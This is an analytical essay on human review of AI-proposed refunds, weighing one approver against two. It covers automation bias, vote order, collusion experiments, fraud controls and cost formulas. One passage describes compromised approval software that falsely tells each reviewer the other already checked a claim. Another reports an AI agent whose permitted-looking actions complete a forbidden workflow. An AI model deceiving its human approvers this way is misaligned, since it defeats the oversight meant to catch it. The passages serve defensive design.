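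AI advice helped reviewers more than it hurt them in a study of legal paperwork, which resembles refund review more closely than mammograms do. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court rulings against defendants who hadn't responded to a lawsuit, and an AI assistant assessed whether each legal requirement was met. Reviewers caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. On most requirements, people with the assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone. Hiding AI advice altogether could therefore make reviewers' decisions worse.

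Reviewers also need a way to say they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. When money depended on their answers, they said "I don't know" somewhat more often and overrode the AI more, which made them more accurate. But they still withheld judgement less often than people without AI advice. A refund screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" makes this worse, and adding a third button for requesting more evidence would take little work.

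Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors judged six cases with AI recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw how accurate the AI was on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

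The traffic light acts as an extra source of information, but it is only partly independent of the agent. Li and Hai found that models from different families often make the same mistakes, so a forged photograph that fools the agent might also get a green light from the other three models. That would reassure both refund reviewers and make them less likely to look closely.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's advice

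A company could ask reviewers to form their own opinion before they see the AI's recommendation, in the hope that people who have committed to an answer will be harder to mislead.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders with 19 radiologists who read chest X-rays. Eleven saw the image and the AI's estimate together, while eight made a provisional diagnosis first. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so judging first made them more independent of the AI but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

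*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger randomised trial that compared the two orders with 70 US doctors. Twenty-seven could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each case. The other 43 wrote down their own answers before consulting it. The researchers scored each case on its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the recommended next steps.

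Doctors who used the AI first scored 85% and those who used it second scored 82%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored close to 90% by itself, so the doctors usually benefited from following it. The trial doesn't show which order protects people better when the AI is wrong, because Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors in its advice.

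Among doctors who followed the instructions, those who judged first also took longer, averaging 723 seconds per case compared with 631 seconds in the AI-first group. If judging first added the same 92 seconds to each refund review, two reviewers would together spend about 51 extra hours on 1,000 refunds.

People sometimes abandon a correct judgement even after writing it down. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these switches from right to wrong more frequent, but it seemed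 to make the errors larger.

The first answer is still useful as a record. Re-examining only the 67 changed assessments, about 12% of the total, would have covered every case in which the AI overturned a correct judgement. A shop could similarly save each reviewer's first vote and inspect a refund more closely if a reviewer switches to "approve" after seeing the agent's recommendation.

The best order may depend on the task. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared two ways of showing AI advice, alongside a pair of faces or separately, and concluded that no single arrangement suits every use.

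Reviewers know the agent's recommendation before they open a refund file, because they receive only the cases in which the agent proposed a refund. Hiding the words "refund $4,800" would conceal the amount but not the recommendation to pay.

The shop could solve this by mixing in some claims that the agent refused. Reviewers would see the complaint, photographs and order record, then enter the amount they would pay, if any. The software would show them the agent's decision only after that. This would take more of their time, but it would also find some customers the agent wrongly turned away, and the shop needs to sample refused claims anyway.

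AI advice can also lose its independence when the AI sees the user's answer. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, compared with 3% of those where it hadn't. A refund reviewer who wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore ask a question such as "Was this sofa broken on arrival?" without giving their own answer.

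### Original records and different questions

Reading the original records is the most direct protection against a bad summary, but it takes time. A customer may have sent 30 messages, most of them about delivery times. If the shop doesn't have time for both reviewers to read everything, then judging by the figures above, one of them should probably work from the originals without the summary.

An option that takes less work is to attach the supporting text to each statement in the summary. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document evaluation tool that does this. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation first, and then the tool shows the AI's results beside theirs, with excerpts from the source document. They can check the AI's claims without repeating all its work. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on an academic paper but didn't test whether it helps people find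 more errors. Excerpts should help reviewers catch invented facts, but if the summary omits a message, there would be no excerpt to alert them to it.

Checking the original record also doesn't correct a misunderstanding that both reviewers share. The Citibank checker looked at the actual entry in Flexcube, and the shop's two reviewers looked at the actual delivery date, but they needed the manual or the current policy beside the record. The software could display the 60-day rule next to the delivery date or, better, calculate whether the claim is in time. The shop could also choose reviewers who learned the job from different people, although both might still have used the June guide.

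Reviewers who answer different questions are less likely to make the same mistake. One might check whether the photographs show the sofa on the order, while the other checks how much the shop has already paid or replaced. But then only one reviewer considers each question. Suppose half of the 50 bad refunds have a false photograph and half have a wrong amount. If each reviewer looks for only one of these faults and misses 20% of those cases, the shop pays 10 bad refunds, as it would with a single approver. Specialising would have to make the reviewers considerably more accurate to justify the second salary.

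The shop can avoid most of this loss by having the two reviewers start with different evidence before each decides whether the shop should pay $4,800. One starts with the customer's messages and photographs, and the other with the order, payment and warehouse records. This takes longer than splitting the work, but both reviewers have a chance to catch each fault.

### Hidden votes or visible votes

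A reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a refund has reason to expect it to be valid. To prevent this, the software can send the case to both reviewers at once and hide each reviewer's vote and comments until both have voted. A written policy is unlikely to be enough, since nurses in the Sydney hospital almost always shared information despite a rule to check separately.

The second reviewer must also receive cases that the first has rejected. Otherwise, the second reviewer would know that the first had approved every case they receive. With the earlier invented figures, the first reviewer rejects about 88 of 1,000 proposals, so hiding the votes adds about 88 reviews that can't change the outcome.

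Hidden votes also stop one reviewer from warning the other. Suppose the first reviewer comments that a photograph looks slightly odd but approves the refund anyway. Reading that comment might be enough for the second reviewer to spot a forgery. The shop can recover most of this information by revealing both votes and comments once the reviewers have finished, then letting either withdraw an approval before the refund is paid. It shouldn't let them change a rejection to an approval then, because a confident colleague could talk a reviewer out of a well-founded objection.

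The draft standard EP-QUORUM recommends the opposite when reviewers approve high-value actions in a fixed order. Schrock says the software should show each reviewer the earlier reviewers' decisions. This is meant to prevent software designed to deceive from misleading reviewers separately. Such software might display a message to the customer support reviewer that finance has already verified the claim, and a message to the finance reviewer that customer support has. Both signatures would be valid, although each person relied on a check that never took place. The deception would be harder to maintain if the finance reviewer could read what customer support decided and why.

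This security argument concerns a different danger from one reviewer copying another, and the shop can deal with both. Schrock also recommends that the software that verifies the approvals flag any differences in what the reviewers received. It can compare fixed copies of the two case files without revealing either vote. The comparison has to run outside the software that displays the files, because a compromised program could falsely report that they match.

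For ordinary refunds, hidden votes are probably better when both reviewers answer the same question, because a shop is much more likely to have a reviewer who trusts a colleague too readily than criminals controlling its approval screen. Visible decisions make more sense when the second reviewer needs the first one's finding. For example, finance can't calculate a partial refund until customer support has decided which parts of a sofa are damaged. The first finding then influences the second reviewer, so the shop should expect the second review to catch fewer of the first reviewer's mistakes.

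### Two separate verifications under the EU's AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two people to separately verify a remote biometric identification. The rule covers software that picks a person out of a crowd, for example, but not systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

The exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum could greatly reduce the rule's practical effect, because authorities in those areas are among the most likely users of such systems.

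The word "separately" suggests independent reviews, but the Act doesn't require hidden votes or different evidence. Under its introductory text, the two people may include the system's operator, and automatic logs of their separate verifications could be sufficient. Two employees could therefore look at the same two photographs, knowing that the AI matched them, and both confirm the match. Another paragraph of Article 14 addresses this risk by requiring that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not be enough, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan performed.

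The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements, but EU legislators have since agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Article 14(5) doesn't cover refunds, so a shop that wants two separate reviews of a $4,800 payment has to write its own rule. That rule can be more precise than the Act by specifying which records each reviewer opens and when each one sees the other's vote.

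## Fraud, collusion and stolen accounts

A reviewer can approve a bad refund on purpose, and a customer can invent the damage. A second vote helps against some kinds of fraud but not others. In the table, an honest reviewer approves 20% of bad refunds, as in the earlier illustrations, and the dishonest reviewers are assumed to get a vote on the case.

| Who is cheating | Bad refunds paid with one approver | Bad refunds paid with a two-reviewer vote |
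| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer with a false claim | 20% | 4% if the reviewers' misses are independent, 12% if ρ = 0.5 |
| One dishonest reviewer | 100% | 20% |
| Two reviewers acting together | 100% | 100% |
| One person who controls two reviewers' accounts | 100% | 100% |

The second vote makes the biggest difference against a single dishonest reviewer, who could otherwise pay a friend $4,800 without anyone's help. But all the protection comes from the one honest colleague. A dishonest reviewer who can choose when to act will wait for a busy afternoon, or for a colleague who never opens the photographs, so the real figure could be well above 20%. Because either reviewer can veto a claim, a dishonest one could also hold up a valid claim and ask the customer for a share.

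*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by insiders. Customer service departments accounted for 10% of cases, and the median loss from frauds by three or more people was almost six times that from frauds by one person. Large thefts may need more people, partly because controls like a second vote force thieves to recruit accomplices, so the difference doesn't prove that collusion makes fraud bigger.

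### Customers who keep trying

A customer with a false claim has to fool both reviewers, but can often try again. Suppose someone files ten false claims under different names, and each has a chance p of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. With a single approver (p = 0.2), that is 89%. With two reviewers, it is 34% if their misses are independent (p = 0.04) and 72% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (p = 0.12).

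A second vote makes false claims less profitable, but it won't stop someone who loses nothing when the shop refuses a claim. Image generators make it easy to try again, and a customer who finds a picture that fools both reviewers can use the same trick again. The shop can discourage such attempts by collecting the sofa before it pays, which may be worth the cost of sending a van when the refund is $4,800.

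### A bribery game with one official or two

Two reviewers acting together defeat the vote completely, so its value against insiders depends on how readily pairs collude. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) reports an experiment in Munich with 192 participants, which found that two people were easier to corrupt than one.

Participants played for units worth five euro cents each, in a game with three stages:

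1. A client chose how much of a 12-unit budget to offer an official. The experimenter tripled the offer.
2. The official accepted or rejected it. Officials who accepted kept the whole tripled sum. Officials who rejected it kept a third, and the rest went to "the public", meaning other participants or a medical charity.
3. An official who had accepted then chose whether to do the client a favour. The favour gave the client 16 units, but it cost the official 4 and the public 24. If the official did nothing, the client got no favour and the public lost only 4.

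Everyone kept the same partners for ten rounds, and the instructions used neutral language that didn't reveal the research subject. In some groups, two officials decided together, each first choosing separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the choice against corruption stood. Either official could therefore veto the corrupt choice, like a reviewer in a two-of-two vote.

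| Who decides | Participants | Separate groups | Share of possible deals that ended in a corrupt favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One official, with one client | 48 | 24 | 25% |
| One official at a time, in groups with two officials and two clients | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Two officials together, each paid the full bribe | 48 | 16 | 47% |
| Two officials together, sharing each bribe | 48 | 12 | 42% |

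If two officials each independently went along with a quarter of deals, both would go along with about 6% of them. Even if they always agreed, the figure could only reach 25%. So correlation can't explain rates of 47% or 42%, and deciding together must have changed what people were willing to do. Clients did offer somewhat more to pairs that shared the bribe, but that isn't the whole explanation, because pairs were also more likely than lone officials to do the favour when they received the same large bribe.

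Schikora's explanation is that two people are better than one at working out how to make money. An official who takes a bribe and does nothing in return saves 4 units that round, but the client may stop paying. Pairs returned the favor for large bribes more often than lone officials did, and for small bribes less often, so clients learned that it was worth offering more. In the pairs' messages, 56% of statements argued for a strategy to earn more, and about 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone mentioned the harm, that person or their partner usually followed with an argument for profit, and 82% of those deals went ahead.

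The veto failed because officials who first said no often gave in. When the two officials disagreed at first, pairs that received the full bribe still completed 73% of deals, and pairs that shared it completed 53%. If the first "no" had been final and everyone had otherwise played the same way, only 24% and 22% of all deals, respectively, would have gone ahead. That is about the rate for one official, so adding a second would have made little difference. These results also support making a rejection final before reviewers can discuss it.

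### Experiments that point the other way

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups acted more corruptly than individuals did. This was true of people offering and receiving bribes in both China and Germany, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tests a bribery game in which two people had to agree to offer a bribe. This requirement made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The nearest equivalent at a refund desk is a fraud that needs two dishonest customers, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of adding a reviewer.

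In a laboratory experiment, adding a second official reduced corruption by making bribers less certain of success. But the benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the lowest bribe the official would take. An employee who can tell customers which reviewers are open to bribes could remove the benefit of a second refund reviewer in the same way.

One possible reason for the mixed results is that partners could message each other in Schikora's experiment and in Frank and colleagues', but not in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's. Horten's student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (2018), tested the effect of communication with 177 people. A bribe worked only if two officials accepted it, and half the groups could chat for 30 seconds first.

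Individual officials accepted 50% of bribes without chat and 52% with it. Without chat, both officials accepted 25% of bribes, exactly what we would expect if they decided independently. With chat, both accepted 41%, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.56. Chatting apparently let the officials find out what the other would do, without making them greedier. This is weak evidence because the participants played for snacks instead of money, but it fits the case for hiding votes until both reviewers have finished.

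Hidden votes may not be enough, because sharing a decision can itself make dishonesty easier. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) compared officials who could accept a bribe from a citizen with officials who could take the same money alone. The payoffs were identical for everyone affected, yet officials were 9 percentage points more likely to take the bribe. Verbel attributes this to shared responsibility. Similarly, a reviewer might feel less guilty about approving a friend's claim if a colleague also has to approve it.

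### What carries over to a refund desk

Everyone in these games could earn something by being corrupt. A refund reviewer normally gains nothing by approving a stranger's claim, so Schikora's 47% can't be used to estimate how often reviewers would collude. The games are relevant when a customer offers reviewers money or one reviewer suggests to another that they split a false refund.

Even then, the furniture shop has advantages that the experimenters deliberately left out. Schikora's officials met the same client ten times and couldn't be caught, though a 4-unit cost represented that risk. A sofa customer may appear only once, usually doesn't know who will vote, and would have to win over both reviewers, who could lose their jobs. But the reviewers may have known each other for years, and software can't stop them from sharing information over lunch.

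An AI agent can't take a bribe, but people can fool it, so colluders don't need to recruit it. If an employee prepared the refund instead, two corrupt reviewers would also have to deceive that employee or give them a share.

### Random assignment and rotation

Would-be colluders have to find each other and then trust each other not to cheat. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in a game with 378 students. Two players rolled dice privately and reported the results one after the other. If both reported a six, each earned 6 units, which gave them a reason to lie together. But the second player could report a five instead and take all 11 units.

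When players could see what everyone in their group of six had reported in the previous round, pairs both reported six in 39% of their games. When players knew only the last report of an anonymous partner, this fell to 9%. They still chose to take part 84% of the time, so having less information made collusion less successful but didn't deter many people from trying.

Random assignment creates some of the same uncertainty, because a dishonest reviewer doesn't know who will cast the other vote. If two of N reviewers are colluding, the chance that software draws both for a particular refund is

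2 / (N(N − 1)).

If two reviewers collude and each case goes to two reviewers drawn at random, both colluders will be drawn in one case out of 45 (about 2%) with a pool of ten reviewers, and in one out of six with a pool of four. A two-of-three rule is weaker against collusion, because the colluders need only be among the three people drawn. With ten reviewers, they can outvote the honest third reviewer in one case out of 15, unless that reviewer has a veto.

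These odds hold only if nobody can influence the draw. If reviewers pick cases from an open queue, two colluders can take the same one. If they can let a request expire and have new reviewers drawn each time, they have an even chance of being drawn together within 31 attempts. The shop can prevent this by sending a repeated request back to the people who saw it first, or to a manager if one of them is away.

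Rotation moves people off the refund desk before they have time to build enough trust to collude. Andrighetto and colleagues cite an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG in which fraudsters who colluded tended to have worked at the company longer than those who acted alone. This fits the argument for rotation, but long-serving employees may simply have more access to money. Rotation also introduces people to more potential accomplices, so a company with many reviewers may get most of the benefit by assigning them to cases at random, without rotating them.

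### Managers and borrowed accounts

A manager who supervises both reviewers can pressure each of them, so the second vote adds little protection. ACFE found that frauds by owners and executives caused median losses more than nine times those of frauds by ordinary employees. Executives also have access to larger sums, so their power over staff isn't the only explanation. Choosing reviewers with different managers forces a dishonest manager to win over someone outside the team.

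Borrowed or stolen accounts are a separate problem because the software checks for two different people only by comparing their accounts or keys. A reviewer might know a colleague's password from covering for them during a holiday, or an administrator might reset someone's password or create an account for an employee who doesn't exist. The log would then show two names for one person's decision.

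An outsider who steals only one reviewer's account is in the same position as one dishonest reviewer, so the second vote still helps. That protection is lost if both reviewers enter their passwords on the same fake login page, or if a thief can use a stolen administrator account to reset both passwords.

Each reviewer should have a separate login tied to a physical device they carry, since people lend passwords more readily than phones. Whoever creates accounts shouldn't be able to vote, and the shop can check its list of reviewers against the payroll. It can also text reviewers whenever their account approves a large refund, so the real owner of a borrowed account finds out.

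### Audits after payment

Some frauds will get past these controls, so somebody who didn't vote should later re-examine a random sample of paid refunds. If the auditor checks 10% of refunds and recognises every fraud in the sample, two colluding reviewers have a 10% chance of being caught if they steal once and a 65% chance if they steal ten times.

Assigning reviewers at random makes suspicious patterns easier to see. Ten reviewers form 45 possible pairs, so if the shop holds 900 refunds a year for review, each pair should handle about 20. A pair that has approved 60 is worth a closer look, and so is a customer whose claims keep reaching the same two people.

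A small chance of being caught can deter people if the penalty is severe. *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) found that a 0.3% chance of being removed from the experiment without pay significantly reduced corruption. But *Deterrence versus intrinsic motivation* (Schulze and Frank, 2003) found that monitoring also destroyed people's motivation to be honest, so it could raise or lower corruption overall. Random audits across all employees might cause less resentment than watching particular ones, though that is a guess.

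The shop can also make colluders trust each other less. Margarita Leib, who worked on *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a meta-analysis covering 10,923 participants, suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in a fraud. Each colluder would then worry that the other might report first. Such reports matter, since ACFE found that employees supplied 55% of fraud tips.

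## One approver or two: losses, costs and alternatives

A second vote takes extra reviewer time on every refund above the threshold, including the large majority that were fine. The table compares the two rules on the same 1,000 invented proposals as before, 50 of which are bad.

| | One approver | Two-reviewer vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad refunds paid, of 50 | 10 | 2 if the reviewers' errors are independent, 6 if ρ = 0.5 |
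| Good refunds refused, of 950 | 48 | 93 if independent, 70 if ρ = 0.5 |
| Reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wait | Until one person answers | Until the slower of two people answers |
| Who answers for a mistake | One person | Two people, who can each point to the other |
| One dishonest reviewer | Can pay a false claim alone | Needs a colleague to miss it or join in |

Requiring a second approver adds a fair amount of delay, because each decision has to wait for the slower person. Suppose a reviewer answers half of all requests in 2 hours and the other half in 10, which is 6 hours on average. If two such reviewers get each case at the same time and their response times are independent, both answer in 2 hours only a quarter of the time, and the average wait rises to 8 hours. If the second starts only when the first has finished, the average wait is 12 hours.

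Adding a second approver can more than double staff time. Screening studies for a literature review takes about 60% less time with one person than with two, according to research that Affengruber and colleagues cite, so two people take about 2.5 times as long, perhaps because they also have to settle their disagreements. A refund desk can skip that step by refusing every refund the two approvers disagree on, but some of those customers will complain. The software costs less than the staff time. Citi charges its business customers nothing extra for dual approval, though Kayhan recommends naming at least three possible approvers for each type of transaction, and the company has to train all of them.

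### Experiments with one person and with several

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of one and two human approvers for AI-proposed payments. The nearest experiment comes from criminal justice. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers to predict whether defendants in Florida had reoffended within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a program that several US states have used to predict reoffending. Some 93 people decided alone, and the rest worked in 92 groups of two or three, who discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed.

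Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But groups followed the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, groups followed it 68% of the time, compared with 53% for individuals. Some groups that couldn't agree went with the program's answer.

COMPAS was right about only 57% of the 30 defendants in the pool, so it was a poor guide. The groups also had to agree on an answer, whereas a refund reviewer can reject a request on their own. The experiment is better evidence against letting reviewers discuss a case while seeing the agent's recommendation than against second votes in general.

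Chiang and colleagues also told people the true outcomes and asked them to divide the credit or blame. For correct decisions, people who had decided alone took about 55% of the credit and gave the rest to the program. Group members, who also had teammates to credit, took about 34%. For wrong decisions, people in both conditions accepted about the same blame relative to an equal split, so each person's share was smaller in a group.

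*Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child-protection teams used an algorithm. Teamwork may have helped them benefit from the algorithm, but the researchers couldn't compare teams with individuals.

The literature-screening trial by Gartlehner and colleagues shows the drawback of a second reviewer more clearly. Two screeners missed far fewer relevant studies than one, as described earlier, but *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020) reports that the share of irrelevant studies wrongly kept rose from 21% to 31%. Wrongly keeping a study is equivalent to wrongly rejecting a refund if one screener's vote is enough to keep the study, just as one reviewer's vote is enough to stop a refund.

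If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 37%. The screeners' false alarms overlapped considerably (ρ about 0.36), while their misses hardly did (about 0.06). If refund reviewers behave the same way, a second vote is more worthwhile than the table suggests, because the table uses the same correlation for both kinds of error.

### The case for one accountable approver

An employee who approves a $4,800 refund alone knows that nobody else will catch a mistake. If the photographs turn out to show somebody else's sofa, the manager knows whom to question and retrain. With two reviewers, each can say that the other also approved it. As described earlier, when they worked alone, nurses felt more accountable and supervisors of a simulated plant checked more.

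In *To stop scammers, banks should offer dual approval of transactions*, Roberts argues that ordinary bank customers should be able to require a second person's approval for large transfers. Roberts thinks this would also benefit the bank, because dual approval "broadens responsibility" when a loss occurs. A bank facing an angry customer may welcome that, but a shop that wants its reviewers to feel responsible wants the opposite.

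A single approver is also faster, and extra oversight can cost more than it saves. Columbia Business School (2022) summarises an experiment with 600 government procurement officers in Pakistan, who made 20,000 purchases over two years. Shifting authority to the officers from the monitors who oversaw them reduced prices by 9% on average and shortened approval delays. But the officers were professional human buyers, so this is weak evidence for removing a check on an AI agent.

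The best argument for a single approver may be that the company can spend the second salary on better evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or reject actions proposed by an AI agent. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set, often in a way that was visible only in the agent's earlier steps. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but has filled it with raw invoice data that the user had told it not to send.

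Twenty of the volunteers saw an ordinary approval prompt with a short description of the action. Another twenty saw the user's restriction, the agent's earlier steps and a sentence stating their combined effect. The last row of the table is a calculation, not a result from the experiment.

| Who reviews | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
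| One person, ordinary prompt | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| One person, full evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |
| Two independent people, ordinary prompt | 30% | 84% | 33 seconds in total |

For the same staff time, one well-informed person did slightly better than two poorly informed people would have. The pair would let through 43% of the forbidden actions if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

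The experiment was small, and half of the requests were bad, far more than a refund desk would normally see. The ordinary prompt also left out the facts people needed most, and even a plain chronological log of them cut approvals of forbidden actions to 32.5%. A shop that already gives its reviewers a full case file therefore has less to gain.

Better evidence doesn't stop a dishonest approver, though. Random assignment and later audits make theft harder, but neither requires a second person to agree before the money is paid out.

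### When a second reviewer pays for itself

A second reviewer is worth having when adding one reduces expected losses by more than the added cost. Let A be the amount of the refund, b the share of proposals that are bad, and Δm the fall in the miss rate when a second person votes. If the shop loses the full amount of any refund it wrongly pays, the second vote saves an average of b × Δm × A per proposal.

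The shop pays c for each second review and loses d through delay. It also refuses an extra share Δr of good refunds, and each of those costs it w. The second vote pays for itself if

bΔmA > c + (1 − b)Δr·w + d.

Dividing the right-hand side by bΔm gives the break-even amount.

Suppose that 5% of proposals are bad and a second review costs $8, which is ten minutes' work by someone who costs $48 an hour. Each extra wrong rejection costs $20, and delay costs nothing. If the reviewers err independently, adding the second cuts the miss rate from 20% to 4%, which saves 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.8 cents for every dollar of the refund. It also raises wrong rejections from 5% to 9.75% of good refunds, which adds about 90 cents per proposal and brings the total cost to $8.90. The second review therefore breaks even at a refund of about $1,100 ($8.90 / 0.008).

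| Effect of the second reviewer | Nothing recovered | Half recovered | 90% recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate falls from 20% to 4% (independent) | $1,100 | $2,200 | $11,100 |
| Miss rate falls from 20% to 12% (ρ = 0.5) | $2,100 | $4,200 | $21,100 |
| Miss rate falls by 1 percentage point, no extra wrong rejections | $16,000 | $32,000 | $160,000 |

The last row could describe two reviewers who read the same faulty summary, or a second reviewer who seldom opens the file. If two reviewers become so lax that together they miss as many bad refunds as one careful person, the second vote isn't justified for a refund of any size.

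The columns show how the break-even amount changes when the shop can get some of its money back. If it recovers a share s of wrongly paid refunds, it loses (1 − s)A on average each time, so the break-even amount is 1/(1 − s) times as high. A shop might therefore set a higher threshold for store credit than for bank transfers, because it can cancel the credit until the customer spends it.

The furniture shop's $2,000 threshold is reasonable if its reviewers are close to independent and it recovers little of the money it wrongly refunds. Under those conditions, a second vote on the $4,800 sofa saves $38 on average and costs about $9. If the reviewers are correlated at ρ = 0.5, it saves $19 and costs a little over $8. Delay would narrow the margin, because each dollar of delay cost per refund raises the break-even amount by $125 for independent reviewers and $250 for correlated ones.

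The quality of the agent makes a bigger difference. If only one proposal in 200 is bad, the break-even amounts rise to about $11,200 and $21,200. A company whose agent improves should consider raising its threshold, provided that someone has re-examined enough cases to confirm the improvement. Large claims may attract more fraud than small ones, in which case b rises with the amount and the second vote pays for itself at a lower amount.

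The $20 cost of a wrong rejection is the most questionable figure. It assumes that the customer complains, an employee spends some time on the case, and the shop pays. If the customer sues the shop or never comes back, the cost is much higher. For a $4,800 refund, the second vote stops being worthwhile once each extra wrong rejection costs the shop about $670 with independent reviewers, or $500 at ρ = 0.5. If the shop never corrected the mistake and counted the customer's whole loss ($4,800 here) as its own, a single approver would be better for refunds of any size, because the second vote blocks five or six good refunds for each bad one it stops.

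Insider fraud strengthens the case for a second vote. For refunds of $4,800, that vote costs about $8,900 per 1,000 proposals. If an honest colleague stops 80% of the false claims that a dishonest reviewer tries to pay, the fraud prevented covers this cost when there are about 2.3 such attempts per 1,000 proposals. This estimate excludes thefts that employees don't attempt because they know a colleague also has to approve.

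### More time or a better reviewer

The shop could instead give its single reviewer another ten minutes for each case. To prevent as many wrong approvals as a second reviewer would, the extra time would have to cut the miss rate from 20% to 12% if the two reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, or to 4% if their errors were independent. The 4% target looks very hard to reach with extra time alone, since a reviewer who doesn't recognise a forgery after ten minutes may not recognise it after twenty.

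Hiring a more experienced reviewer might help more than adding a second one. *Paper 2*, a guide to producing literature reviews quickly, cites a study in which experienced screeners working alone missed 3% of relevant studies and less experienced ones missed 6%. Two of the less experienced screeners would together miss 3.2% if their misses were correlated at ρ = 0.5, about the same as one experienced screener, but only 0.4% if their misses were independent.

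### An automated check and the Swedish mammography trial

An automated check costs little per case and isn't affected by fatigue. Hossain and colleagues also tested a program that tracks where an agent's files came from and blocks actions that break the user's restriction. With one agent, it cut the number of test runs in which a forbidden action went ahead from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. But the program needs good records. When some were missing, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. For refunds, a similar program could check whether the warehouse has received the sofa and whether another employee has already sent a replacement.

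Combining people with an automated check has been tested on a much larger scale in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan in European programmes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

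Some scans in the AI group still had two readers, so the result doesn't mean that one radiologist with AI beat two without it. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings for 53,043 women in the AI group, or about 1.15 each, and 109,692 readings for 52,872 women in the other group, or about 2.07 each. At most about 15% of the scans in the AI group had a second reading.

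The trial had no group with one radiologist and no AI, so it can't show how much the second reader contributes. Danish screening data suggest the second reader contributes substantially. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers, compared with 73.9% for two readers with arbitration when they disagreed. Arbitration makes double reading more like a two-of-three vote than like a refund desk's two-of-two rule.

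The difference in detection in the Swedish trial may also overstate the AI's benefit. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. But in the two years after screening, doctors diagnosed only 11 fewer further cancers in the AI group than in the other (82 versus 93). Without the AI, many of the extra cancers might therefore not have come to light within two years.

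Even so, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and did no worse on any of these measures. A refund desk could copy the arrangement by having a separate program score each proposal, but it shouldn't expect the same results. Developers had trained and tested the mammography AI on more than 200,000 examinations, and few shops have that many large refunds with known outcomes. Unlike mammography patients, dishonest customers can also try different photographs until one gets a low score.

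AI support can also make people less likely to raise an alarm. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, pairs of radiologists detected 81% of cancers without AI and 75% with it. Their false alarms fell from 33% to 14% of healthy cases. The drop in detection might be smaller in practice, because half of the scans in the test showed cancer, while the AI's settings suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

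### A second reviewer only for doubtful cases

Sending only suspicious refunds to a second reviewer could keep most of the benefit at a much lower cost. Suppose a program flags 20% of proposals, these include 70% of the bad ones, and reviewers are as accurate as before on both flagged and unflagged proposals. The same calculation then gives a separate break-even amount for each group.

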